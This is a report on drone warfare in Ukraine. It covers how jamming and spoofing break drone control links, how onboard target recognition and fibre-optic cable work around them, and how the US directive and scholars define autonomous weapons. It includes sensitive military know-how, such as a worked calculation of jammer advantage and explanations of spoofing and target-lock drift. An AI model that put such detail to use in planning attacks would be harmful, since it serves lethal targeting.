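# Jamming in the Russia–Ukraine war and the push toward autonomous weapons

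## How jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot

Within a few years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small drones had become a main weapon of both armies. Many are cheap "first-person-view" (FPV) drones, often carrying explosives, which a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

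Most pilots fly these drones by radio, so each army tries to break the other's radio links. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both are forms of electronic warfare, the fight over the radio spectrum. When a jammer breaks the link, the pilot loses control of the drone, often shortly before the strike. Developers in both countries have responded partly by adding a small onboard computer that steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack, toward a target the pilot has picked. In some drones, the software also picks the target.

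Jamming is nearly as old as military radio. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Royal Navy experiments in 1902 and to the Russo-Japanese War soon afterwards, when a Russian operator transmitted over the signals that Japanese forces used to correct their naval gunfire. Today, effective jamming can also cut off a pilot's control of a drone in mid-flight.

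### Three signals

A drone may depend on three signals: commands sent up from the pilot, video sent down from the camera, and positioning signals from satellites. The commands and video make up the control link.

When a drone stops receiving commands, its flight controller, the circuit that keeps it stable, does whatever its builders set it to do: some drones hold their height, some descend, and some cut their motors. If an FPV drone is already diving at a vehicle, losing the link in the last second may make no difference, because momentum carries the drone on. If the link breaks ten seconds earlier, the drone keeps heading for where the vehicle used to be. CSIS calls the link a "tether" and judges that most unmanned systems are useless without it, because they drop to the ground or drift off course.

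When the video fails, the drone still responds to the controls, but the pilot has no picture to steer by. The video receiver is beside the pilot, so a jammer guarding a trench has to drown out the signal from several kilometres away. But as a drone drops towards its target, trees, buildings and hillsides come between it and the pilot, and the picture can break up even without jamming.

FPV pilots can find their way by eye, so they need satellite positioning less than long-range drones do. Long-range drones fly a programmed route for hours, often with nobody watching through a camera. The satellites orbit some 20,000 km up, and their signals are so faint at the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out. A drone that loses the signals estimates its position by adding up the turns and accelerations its motion sensors measure. Small errors accumulate, so the drone strays further the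 longer it flies. The usual remedy is visual navigation, which finds the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground.

Yu and colleagues describe spoofing, in which attackers transmit false satellite signals so that the drone's computer calculates the wrong position and corrects its course to match. An attacker who does this well can lead the drone away and capture it. The difference from jamming is serious for accidents, because a jammed drone mostly fails to arrive, whereas a spoofed drone can arrive somewhere else with its warhead intact and no sign of a fault.

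### Why the link fails near the target

In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance: at twice the distance, a quarter of the power arrives. Take a pilot who transmits 1 watt from 6 km away and a jammer that transmits 10 watts from 300 m away. At the drone, the jammer's signal exceeds the pilot's by a factor of

(10 ÷ 1) × (6,000 ÷ 300)² = 10 × 400 = 4,000.

The jammer's signal reaches the drone 4,000 times stronger than the pilot's. Only a factor of 10 comes from the jammer's extra power, and the other factor of 400 comes from its position. To match that signal, the pilot would have to transmit 4,000 watts from equipment that a crew must carry to the front and hide there.

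The link weakens gradually as the drone approaches the jammer. If a drone flies straight from its pilot to a jammer 6.3 km away, the jammer's signal is about 12 times stronger than the pilot's when the drone is 3 km from the jammer. At 1.5 km it is about 100 times stronger, at 1 km about 280 times, and at 300 m 4,000 times. Radios can tolerate a good deal of interference, so the link survives for some time after the jammer's signal becomes the stronger one. If a particular radio works until the interference is 100 times stronger than the pilot's signal, the pilot loses the drone 1.5 km from the jammer. At 100 km/h, the drone would take another 54 seconds to reach the jammer, with nobody at the controls.

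This calculation assumes that the pilot and the jammer use the same band and similar antennas, with only open air between them and the drone. A pilot who can change bands escapes a jammer that covers only one. A jammer that covers ten channels at once puts a tenth of its power into each, which cuts the 4,000 to 400. An antenna that concentrates the pilot's signal in one direction also helps the pilot. Ground clutter hurts the pilot, because a low-flying drone loses its line of sight to someone 6 km away long before it loses its line of sight to a jammer 300 m away. The 4,000 is therefore only an illustration, but reversing the balance at 300 m would take several corrections in the pilot's favour, and the other side can offset those with more power or a second jammer.

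The drone's video signal travels 6 km to the pilot's receiver, and the jammer's signal travels 6.3 km. If the drone also transmits at 1 watt, the jammer's signal is only about nine times stronger when it arrives. A jammer beside the target is therefore much better at cutting commands than at cutting video, and a pilot may still see a fair picture from a drone that no longer responds.

### What an onboard computer takes over

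An army can move its drones to radio bands that the enemy is not yet jamming, which works until the enemy jams those bands too. It can replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. It can also have the drone fly the last stretch without a link, which requires an onboard computer that can process the camera's images.

Many developers use Jetson modules from the American chip company Nvidia, each a complete small computer on one circuit board. The smaller models are no bigger than a bank card and run on ten or twenty watts, which a drone's battery can spare. A Jetson pairs an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, which performs a great many simple calculations at the same time. Image-recognition software consists largely of such calculations. Nvidia sells the modules for robots, cameras and industrial machines, and the hardware is not specific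 to weapons.

In Ukraine, firms sell this kind of computer as an add-on, a compact chip with the software already installed and sometimes a camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, found the same modules in FPV drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. Cheap chips have little computing power, so the firms train small recognition models on small sets of images and retrain them as conditions at the front change.

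Automatic target recognition software marks the objects in each video frame, sorts them into classes such as tank, truck or person, and scores how well each object matches its class. At target lock, the software fixes on one object and starts to follow it. Terminal guidance then steers the drone to keep that object in the middle of the picture until impact. After target lock, the drone needs no commands, video link or satellite signals.

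Errors can occur at each step. Recognition software can identify only the classes its developers trained it on, and it may give an unfamiliar object a high score in the wrong class. The developers also have to set a minimum score for detections. With a low minimum, the software marks wrecks and bushes as tanks, and with a high one, it misses real tanks under camouflage nets. A lock can slip from one vehicle to another when the two pass close together or when smoke briefly hides the first. The label "truck" also doesn't show which side a truck belongs to, and the two armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

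Whether this guidance defeats a jammer depends on how far away the software can lock on. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers have extended recognition from 300 m to about 1 km on average in combat, and to as much as 2 km in the best conditions. If the radio fails 1.5 km from the target, a drone with a 300 m recognition range loses its pilot well before it can lock on, but a 2 km range lets the pilot pick the target and hand control to the software while the link still works. By CSIS's figures, strikes succeed three to four times as often with such guidance as without it.

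Ukraine's shortage of soldiers would be a reason to automate drones even if nobody could jam their links to their pilots. CSIS estimates that a single FPV drone strike typically takes three to six people, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack.

### Who decides what

News reports use the word "autonomous" for three arrangements that differ in who picks the target.

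| Arrangement | Who finds the target | Who decides to attack it | How long the drone needs its control link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, on the video | The pilot, by locking the software on to it | Until target lock |
| Human in the loop | The software, which proposes targets | A person, who approves or rejects each one | Until approval |
| Autonomous weapon | The software | The software, within limits that people set beforehand | Not at all once activated |

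A person can approve a target only while the drone's video reaches them and their answer reaches the drone, so human approval depends on the same link that the jammer attacks. A drone may well enter the jammed zone before anyone has approved a target, so its designers have to choose whether it then breaks off the attack or carries on alone. Breaking off wastes the drone, but carrying on alone makes it an autonomous weapon for the rest of the flight, however its maker describes it.

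*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "last mile targeting" for software that takes over in a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost its operator. It separates this from the control of weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. For jammed drones, the category should be divided further according to whether the pilot locked on to a target before the link failed, in which case the software is carrying out a person's choice, or the software began searching for a target afterward and selects it itself.

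People who use an autonomous weapon still decide whether to launch it, over what area, for how long, and against which classes of object, but not which particular object it hits. In Ukrainian practice through the end of 2024, as CSIS describes it, people still made that last decision and could override the software.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussion of autonomous weapons starts from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which lawyers and analysts cite as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can pick out and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. A weapon that an operator watches and can override also counts, if it would attack without further input. The directive doesn't bind Russia or Ukraine, but its terms offer a common standard for classifying weapons on both sides.

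Terminal guidance falls outside that definition. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and it lists homing in on a selected target as an example. An operator who sends a drone against the four tanks on a certain road has selected a specific target group. Sending the same drone to attack any tank of a given model within ten kilometres makes it an autonomous weapon, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

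The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for homing missiles that lock on only after launch. The department counts these as semi-autonomous when the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view, but the directive sets no minimum probability. A developer could claim that a drone is semi-autonomous even if it loses its link and then locks on to whatever is where a scout reported a tank two minutes earlier.

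Under the same directive, an unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on what the people in charge intended, software can work exactly as designed and still cause an unintended engagement, for instance by classifying an ambulance as a truck. Friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces, is usually an unintended engagement. A deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful but is not an unintended engagement, because the operator meant to hit them.

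The department lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty code, so designers are supposed to plan for enemy interference. It asks for an acceptable level of risk, not zero risk, which is impossible for any weapon that fires. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except for certain mostly defensive types.

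Governments and scholars disagree over almost all of this vocabulary. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the definitions into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. The standard view, which the United States shares with the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, asks only whether the weapon selects and engages targets by itself. That is a wide net. It catches missiles that home in on radar transmitters, missile-defence systems and even landmines, all of which armies have used for decades. (The American directive leaves mines out by a separate clause.)

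Britain's 2017 doctrine is the clearest official example of a demanding view of autonomy. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that officials chose the definition to suit the declaration. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a drone could choose and kill its own target over Ukraine without counting as autonomous under that definition. Britain softened its wording in 2022.

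A group of government experts that meets under a United Nations weapons convention has since agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. Its wording is close to the American one but adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this barely narrows the definition, because a system built only to shoot down missiles or aircraft can also kill people when debris falls on a town.

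Other critics focus on how people apply the American categories. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy, points out that many existing weapons fit several categories depending on their operating mode. The problem is worse for drones, since a software update can move one from terminal guidance to choosing its own targets with no visible change to the aircraft. CSIS objects that readers apply the definition only to the aircraft, when the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets may be what selects them. It urged extending the definition to that software after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update, and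 sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap while the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons.

People who would rather regulate the human role have the same problem. They usually call for "meaningful human control", but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" vague and contentious and proposes "mindful" instead. It is hard to see how a drone crew would apply either word with a few seconds of video left.

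Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy in law or policy, and Ukrainian sources often call a drone autonomous when it merely has some navigation or targeting software. CSIS states in one passage of *Defining Autonomy* that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and in a later one that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements can both be true only if "autonomous" describes a drone that plans its whole mission in the first passage and a drone that picks its own target in the second. When judging an attack, it is useful to establish who or what picked the object that the drone hit.

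Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and at that scale even a very reliable weapon will sometimes hit the wrong thing. More launches bring more accidents even if the accident rate, the chance that a single use ends in an unintended engagement, stays the same. Does fielding such weapons quickly and in large numbers also raise that rate?

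## Russia's Lancet and the turn to fibre-optic drones

In the second half of 2023, Russia began using the Lancet-3, an attack drone whose makers advertised that it could finish a strike without its pilot. It is a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives on a target, destroying itself. Two soldiers launch it from a catapult, usually after a separate reconnaissance drone has found the target. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* gives its range as roughly 40 km, its top speed as 80 to 110 km/h and its warhead as 1 to 3 kg, based partly on claims by the manufacturer, ZALA Aero. The Lancet has destroyed a good deal of Ukrainian armour and artillery, including Western-supplied vehicles.

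Ukrainians who took apart a captured Lancet found a Jetson TX2, one of the small Nvidia computers that Ukrainian developers also use. Faragasso writes in the report's summary that this computer lets the Lancet seek and track objects by itself, but the report later calls the ability "purported". The later wording is safer because the module is evidence that the Lancet could run recognition software, but not that the software worked.

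Public signs of the software came from videos of strikes. The EurAsian Times article *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* described two strikes, one on an RM-70 rocket launcher nine kilometres from the front on 18 October 2023 and one on a Czech-built DANA self-propelled gun a few days later. It reported that the drone identified and struck both targets without human intervention. The visible evidence was a faint green box around the crosshairs as the drone dived on the DANA. Later clips often showed a similar box that moved with the target, and a "target locked" notice.

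A moving box in the video requires software that can follow an object, but the box could be marking the target for an operator who is still flying the drone. Viewers can't tell the difference. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* made this point in February 2024. It weakens most of what people were then writing about the Lancet, whether they were impressed or dismissive.

### A strike on a pile of debris

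Within months of the first clips, footage showed the target lock malfunctioning. In a clip from late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves away at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, includes the clip and also reports glitches in the lock mode through late 2023 and early 2024. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but the Institute found no sign of them going after camouflaged targets.

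If the crew meant to hit the vehicle, the strike on the debris was an unintended engagement in the American sense. It was harmless only by luck, since the same failure could have happened if the second object had been something other than rubble.

On 14 February David Hambling, a freelance journalist writing for Forbes, pointed out that the box and the notice had disappeared from every Lancet video of roughly the previous two weeks. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and then recalled it. Breaking Defense reports that three specialists thought this was probable: Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA, and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory. Kott added that he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist. Pettyjohn had already called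 the claims of autonomous targeting unverified, and she warned that Russian manufacturers routinely exaggerate what their weapons can do.

Two weeks of clips is weak evidence of a recall, especially since someone chose which clips to post. By 1 March, SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) had described videos in which the display named the type of vehicle, such as a Leopard 2 tank or a Gvozdika self-propelled gun, where it had previously shown only the general lock notice. ZALA may have withdrawn a faulty version, or it may have been replacing one version with the next. Either way, its engineers were still correcting the software after soldiers had begun to attack with it.

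Outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate from this evidence because they don't know how many dives the software controlled or how many of those hit the wrong object.

Russian claims have since grown bolder. The Russian site www1.ru, in *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026), credits ZALA with a guidance system that recognises types of target by their appearance, steers the Lancet toward their weakest points, and finds and attacks them with no operator in the final stretch. It lists a Swedish-British Viking tracked carrier among the vehicles hit. The claim is easier to believe in 2026 than it was in 2023, because recognition software has improved. But the evidence is a list of hits, and a weapon that struck the wrong vehicle one time in five could produce the same list.

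### How a lock slips

Target lock is less firm than its name suggests. At lock, the software stores a small patch of the picture. In each new video frame, it searches near the object's last known position and moves the box to the closest match for that patch. There is always a closest match, even after the target vehicle has driven behind a wall, so developers can set a minimum similarity below which the software stops tracking. If they set it too low, the box settles on whatever is nearby.

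The software also has to update the stored patch from recent frames during the dive, because a vehicle that covers a few dozen pixels at first may fill the frame at the end, and the camera may see its side first and its roof last. Anything else inside the box also goes into the patch, such as road, a wall or rubble beside the vehicle. If the box sits slightly off-centre in one frame, the next patch contains a little more rubble and matches rubble a little better. This is called drift, and after enough frames the software is following the rubble instead of the vehicle, though its similarity score may be as high as ever.

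Tracking drift would explain the January footage, but so would dust, smoke or a steering fault, and it is not possible to tell which from the video alone. Software that identifies vehicle types should be less likely to drift onto rubble, since rubble does not look like a tank such as the Leopard 2. It offers much less protection against the error most likely to kill friendly soldiers, in which the tracking box slips from one truck to another of the same model.

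An operator who is watching could in principle take back control if the Lancet's lock slips, but only through a working control link, which a jammed drone no longer has. At 110 km/h the Lancet covers about 30 metres a second, so if the lock slips 60 metres from the target, the operator has about two seconds to notice, decide and act.

### A cable in place of software

While ZALA struggled with its tracker, other Russian developers adapted the trailing wire that armies have used for decades to steer missiles. A fibre-optic drone uses a glass cable thinner than fishing line, which unwinds from a spool on the drone so that the drone does not have to drag it. Commands and video travel through the glass as light, so the drone needs no radio transmitter or antenna, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact.

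The Institute for the Study of War suggests that Russia developed fibre-optic control and machine vision in parallel, probably because its developers hoped to gain an advantage without waiting for the software to mature. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic* (2026) dates the first Russian fibre-optic drones to 2023. Sutea's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports that they appeared in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region.

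The Ukrainians in Kursk depended on a single road, from Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha, and Russian pilots could watch and strike it regardless of the jammers that convoys carried. Over seven months of fighting, Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers, and its troops withdrew in March 2025. Sutea says the drones helped make the position unsustainable. "Helped" is fair, since a force with one supply road is vulnerable to most weapons. He also observes that a disproportionate share of Russian fibre-optic strikes took place in Kursk, but this is weaker evidence than the vehicle losses because it relies on videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish.

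The fibre-optic cable matters for accidents because it lets a person keep choosing the target. A pilot can see that a truck is an ambulance and pull away in the last second. Pilots also misidentify things, and some attack civilians on purpose, but the cable adds no new way for the weapon to hit something nobody chose.

### What the cable costs

The fibre-optic spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), so the drone has to carry less explosive or a smaller battery. The spool also shifts the drone's balance, so manufacturers have to adapt the aircraft. The pilot needs to fly low and in a straight line to keep the cable from sagging or catching on obstacles, according to an interviewee in Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). In winter, frost can make the cable glint.

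A kink or an uneven turn on the spool can also ruin bare glass fibre, and soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that the fibre still sometimes fails to unwind properly in flight. If it snaps, the pilot loses the drone. One crew made three or four runs under fire to collect drones that turned out to be defective. Russia buys ready-wound spools from China, while Ukrainian firms had to learn winding almost from nothing, mostly on homemade machines. A brief power cut can stop these machines in the middle of a batch.

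These problems grow with distance. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran Ukraine's drone programmes as a minister, described the first 50 km models to reach the front as heavy, sensitive to wind and hampered by obstacles, Odessa Journal reported. Demand from data centres has also raised the price of optical fibre, and 404 Media judges the drones far less cost-effective in 2026 than they were three years earlier.

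Both armies have expanded their use of fibre-optic drones regardless. Ukraine's former defence minister Denys Shmyhal put deliveries at 352,000 between July 2025 and his departure about six months later, or close to 60,000 a month. The maker of one Russian model, the Knyaz Vandal, claims to build as many as 50,000 a month. In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry delivered 92 per cent of the previous year's total in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. At that pace, deliveries in 2026 would be nearly three times those of 2025.

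Figures for the share of drones that fly on cable vary widely, mainly because people are counting different things. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic models made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the whole front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they were 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast in 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator in Kharkiv region estimated that they made up 90 per cent of Russian attack drones in the combat area there. The Kharkiv figure is one soldier's estimate, and the National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces. Nobody has published a figure for the entire front since January's, but the share has almost certainly risen well above 15 per cent.

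The range of fibre-optic drones has also grown. At the start of 2026, most Ukrainian units worked at 15 to 25 km, and a few were trying 40 to 50. By then the Ukrainian firm Ptashka Drones had released video of strikes at up to 50 km, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*. The operator in Kharkiv region said that Russian spools there had grown from 20 or 30 km in 2025 to 50 km in 2026. In November, Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reported that a Chinese manufacturer was offering reels of up to 100 km on the Russian market. A drone that can lift such a reel may have little capacity left for a warhead.

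### Whether jamming forces autonomy

In 2024 and early 2025, jamming was intense and both armies had working prototypes of machine vision, yet both turned mainly to fibre-optic cable. This does not fit the common argument that once the enemy can cut the link, a drone has to make its own decisions or fail. As late as May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer with nearly two years of testing still described its guidance software as "raw", and a Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre.

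The position of Russia's jammers helps explain the turn to fibre-optic drones. One Ukrainian chief executive complained to interviewers in 2024 that Russia was placing them along the front line rather than beside likely targets, so crews had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. Terminal guidance doesn't help when the link fails that early, but a fibre-optic cable works from take-off.

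Armies could also respond to jamming by using more drones. In early 2024 Pettyjohn observed that neither side was paying for better protection against jamming, because it would have made the drones too expensive. Both preferred to buy many drones and count on some getting through. That approach doesn't require autonomy either, but it takes many pilots.

In January 2026 at least 85 per cent of drones on the front were not controlled by cable, and jammers could still reach most of those. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, therefore overstates the cable's effect when it says that it made the electronic warfare race obsolete in 2024. The study dates the big push to put machine learning and AI into drones to 2025, a year after the cable had given both armies a way around jamming. This timing suggests that jamming was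 not the only reason for autonomy, since the cable would otherwise probably have reduced some of the demand for it.

Fibre-optic cable arguably removes only part of the incentive to make drones autonomous. It runs out after some tens of kilometres, suits drones that fly low and straight, and is useless for aircraft that must cover several hundred kilometres. Beyond the cable's range, jamming remains a good reason to put a computer on board. Within that range, the choice between cable and onboard software depends on cost, weight and manpower, and an army can choose differently for drones of the same model. Russia flies an AI-guided version of its cheap Molniya drone, yet NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that it stepped up its use of cable-guided Molniyas in November. The Institute for the Study of War had relayed a Ukrainian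 radio expert's warning that converting the drone to cable means a smaller warhead and a shorter range. Russian commanders evidently accept those drawbacks on some missions.

Jamming created demand for drones that could withstand it, and fibre-optic drones met much of that demand while keeping a person in control. Autonomy continued to grow, so other pressures were also driving it.

### Scarce pilots and hunted pilots

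Fibre-optic cable does not ease the shortage of pilots and may make it worse. In October 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War that the Russian forces facing it still relied largely on radio drones because they lacked operators trained to fly fibre-optic ones. If the later estimate of 90 per cent is roughly right, Russia has since found or trained them, but doing so took time.

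A fibre-optic drone also needs its pilot's attention for the whole flight. At 60 km/h, it takes 25 minutes to reach a target 25 km away, so one pilot can carry out about two such attacks an hour even if nothing goes wrong and somebody else prepares every drone. Software can reduce the pilot time each attack needs. According to Breaking Defense, the hope behind the early AI drones was that conscripts with brief training would point and click on targets, and that one person would oversee many drones at once. Kostiuk and colleagues found that this had been only partly achieved by early 2026. Software was reducing the pilot's work in the most dangerous phases of flight, but people still made the lethal decisions.

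Pilots are also targets because the enemy can trace a radio transmission to its sender and attack with artillery or another drone. Terminal guidance lets a pilot stop transmitting once the drone has locked onto its target, and a crew that launches a fully autonomous weapon can leave immediately.

Fibre-optic cable competes quite well with autonomy software as a way to protect pilots, because the drone gives off no signal to trace. The cable itself leads back toward the pilot, but the interviewee in Euromaidan Press remarked that following any one cable becomes nearly impossible once enough of them lie across the fields. Although the pilot still has to stay at the other end until the strike is over, I expect the scarcity of pilots to be a stronger motive for autonomy than the danger to them, at least in units with a good supply of fibre.

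### One click against a Shahed

The need for speed is clearest in air defence. Russia sends hundreds of long-range attack drones like the Iranian-designed Shahed at Ukrainian cities in a single night. Ukraine at first shot many of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones, then turned to machine-gun teams on trucks and small interceptor drones. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute part of this shift to attack drones becoming harder to jam, which meant that defenders had to hit them physically. This increased the demand for automation.

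A rough calculation shows why a human pilot struggles to hit one Shahed after another. Suppose a Shahed flies at 180 km/h, an interceptor flies at 250 km/h, and the interceptor's camera picks out the target at 500 metres. If they meet head-on, they close at 430 km/h, or about 120 metres a second, and the pilot has about four seconds to line up the hit. If the interceptor chases from behind, it closes at only 70 km/h and the pilot has about 26 seconds, but must first get it into position behind the target, often in the dark.

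In June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced an interceptor that takes over most of this work. According to InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026), the operator watches the tracks of incoming drones on a screen, selects one and gives the order with a single click. The interceptor then launches and flies toward the target by itself, and as it gets close, its software recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. Fedorov said that the system automates 95 per cent of the process, from launch to destruction, and that its developer had gone from prototype to combat in less than a year. *Ukrainian Drones Now Autonomously Down Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the interceptor passed its combat test in Kharkiv region with support from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defence start-ups, and that production was already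 expanding.

In the remarks that InternetUA quotes, Fedorov does not explain what the 95 per cent measures, which could be steps, minutes or the operator's workload. The remaining 5 per cent evidently includes the choice of target, which is the part that matters for classification. Because a person selects each Shahed, the interceptor appears semi-autonomous under the American directive, provided that it attacks the object the operator clicked on. But the software recognises its target only on approach, after launch, so it might confuse that object with another nearby. Confusing two Shaheds would not matter, since the defenders want both destroyed. Mistaking a Ukrainian aircraft or another interceptor for the target would, and a successful test against a Shahed does not show how the software would treat either.

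In October 2026 *Новий український перехоплювач уже збиває реактивні дрони*, an article on the Ukrainian site Texty, reported that after a month of development a new interceptor had brought down two jet-powered Geran-5 drones on their way to Kyiv. Its developers, including Fedorov's team, were still planning to automate the interception, so speed alone had not made automation indispensable, even against jets. However, two drones are a very small raid, and on a night with several hundred in the air Ukraine would run short of pilots long before it ran short of interceptors.

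## Ukraine's add-on guidance modules

Ukrainian attack drones with add-on guidance modules divide the work between a person and software much like the one-click interceptor, but a pilot still does most of the flying. Several dozen Ukrainian firms sell these modules.

One of these firms, The Fourth Law, makes a module called the TFL-1. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, used to sell cameras that let people watch their pets and toss them treats by phone. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units fly the firm's Lupynis drone with the module.

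### One attack, step by step

In October 2026, NPR watched a test flight in a field outside Kyiv, where an employee drove a car along a dirt road as the target. A pilot with the call sign Professor steered the drone by hand, using video on a monitor, and selected the car. When a red flash on the screen showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the moving car. In combat, it would have carried an explosive.

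The module takes over for roughly the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 km/h. For its 2025 study, CSIS saw the same firm's guidance demonstrated with a truck as the target. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another controls the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. A close outline keeps the road out of the image the software is trying to match, which should reduce the kind of drift that may explain the Lancet's strike on rubble.

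The developers trained the network on hours of combat footage. The head of the test team, call sign Stab, told NPR that the network recognises vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The test target was an old civilian car, which could also be a target in the war because soldiers on both sides drive such cars. Stab said the drones won't go rogue because people select the target. However, people make that choice before the drone locks on, and the drone then follows the car whatever happens on the road.

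### Three modules compared

The Ukrainian firm ZIR System sells a module the size of a bar of soap that both finds and follows targets. According to CSIS, its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Online.ua's *A company from Ukraine presented AI for controlling combat drones* reports much the same list from ZIR's product presentation. ZIR says the module locks on from 1 km away, works without a link at up to 3 km, hits within about 90 cm and can follow a vehicle moving at 64 km/h. The firm trained the software on publicly available data.

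At least two of those eight classes are named for civilian vehicles. The developers have a reason to include them, since both armies use ordinary cars and vans near the front. But a label such as "minivan" identifies only the type of vehicle, so the pilot has to work out from the video whether soldiers or a family are inside.

NORDA Dynamics, a rival founded by volunteers, started with a simpler method. With its Underdog module, the pilot places a cursor over an object in the picture, such as a car or a building, and approves an attack on it. The firm calls this step pixel lock, and it doesn't require the software to classify the object. *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that NORDA's systems can also include a model that recognises and classifies military equipment.

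A reporter for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) watched NORDA's pilot chase a black SUV with a drone for half an hour. As the pilot turned the drone, the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and he could have locked the drone onto his own van before he steered away. A tired crew could lock onto a friendly vehicle in the same way, and pixel lock alone would not prevent it.

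| Module | What the software can pick out | Distance to the target | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | Vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks, flying objects | Takes over for the last 500 m or so | October 2026 |
| ZIR | Infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles, tanks | Locks on at 1 km, works alone at up to 3 km | March 2025 |
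| Underdog | Whatever the pilot marks, with an optional model for military equipment | 400 m in early versions, 2,000 m by summer 2025 | December 2025 |

Other manufacturers advertise shorter distances. Dwarf Engineering gives a maximum of 400 to 800 metres for its module, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*. TAF Drones claimed in 2025 that its module could lock onto a stationary target from 500 metres but a moving one only from 150, UNITED24 Media reported. Any single figure for lock distance may therefore be misleading, since a firm can quote the one for a parked truck in daylight.

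The pilot's choice of target can also be imprecise. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says the makers of his system trained it on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he sets a point during the approach, 2 or 3 km from a car (presumably the drone's distance from it), the software adjusts to the car automatically. This spares him from placing the point perfectly, but if two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone attacks.

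### Drones per hit

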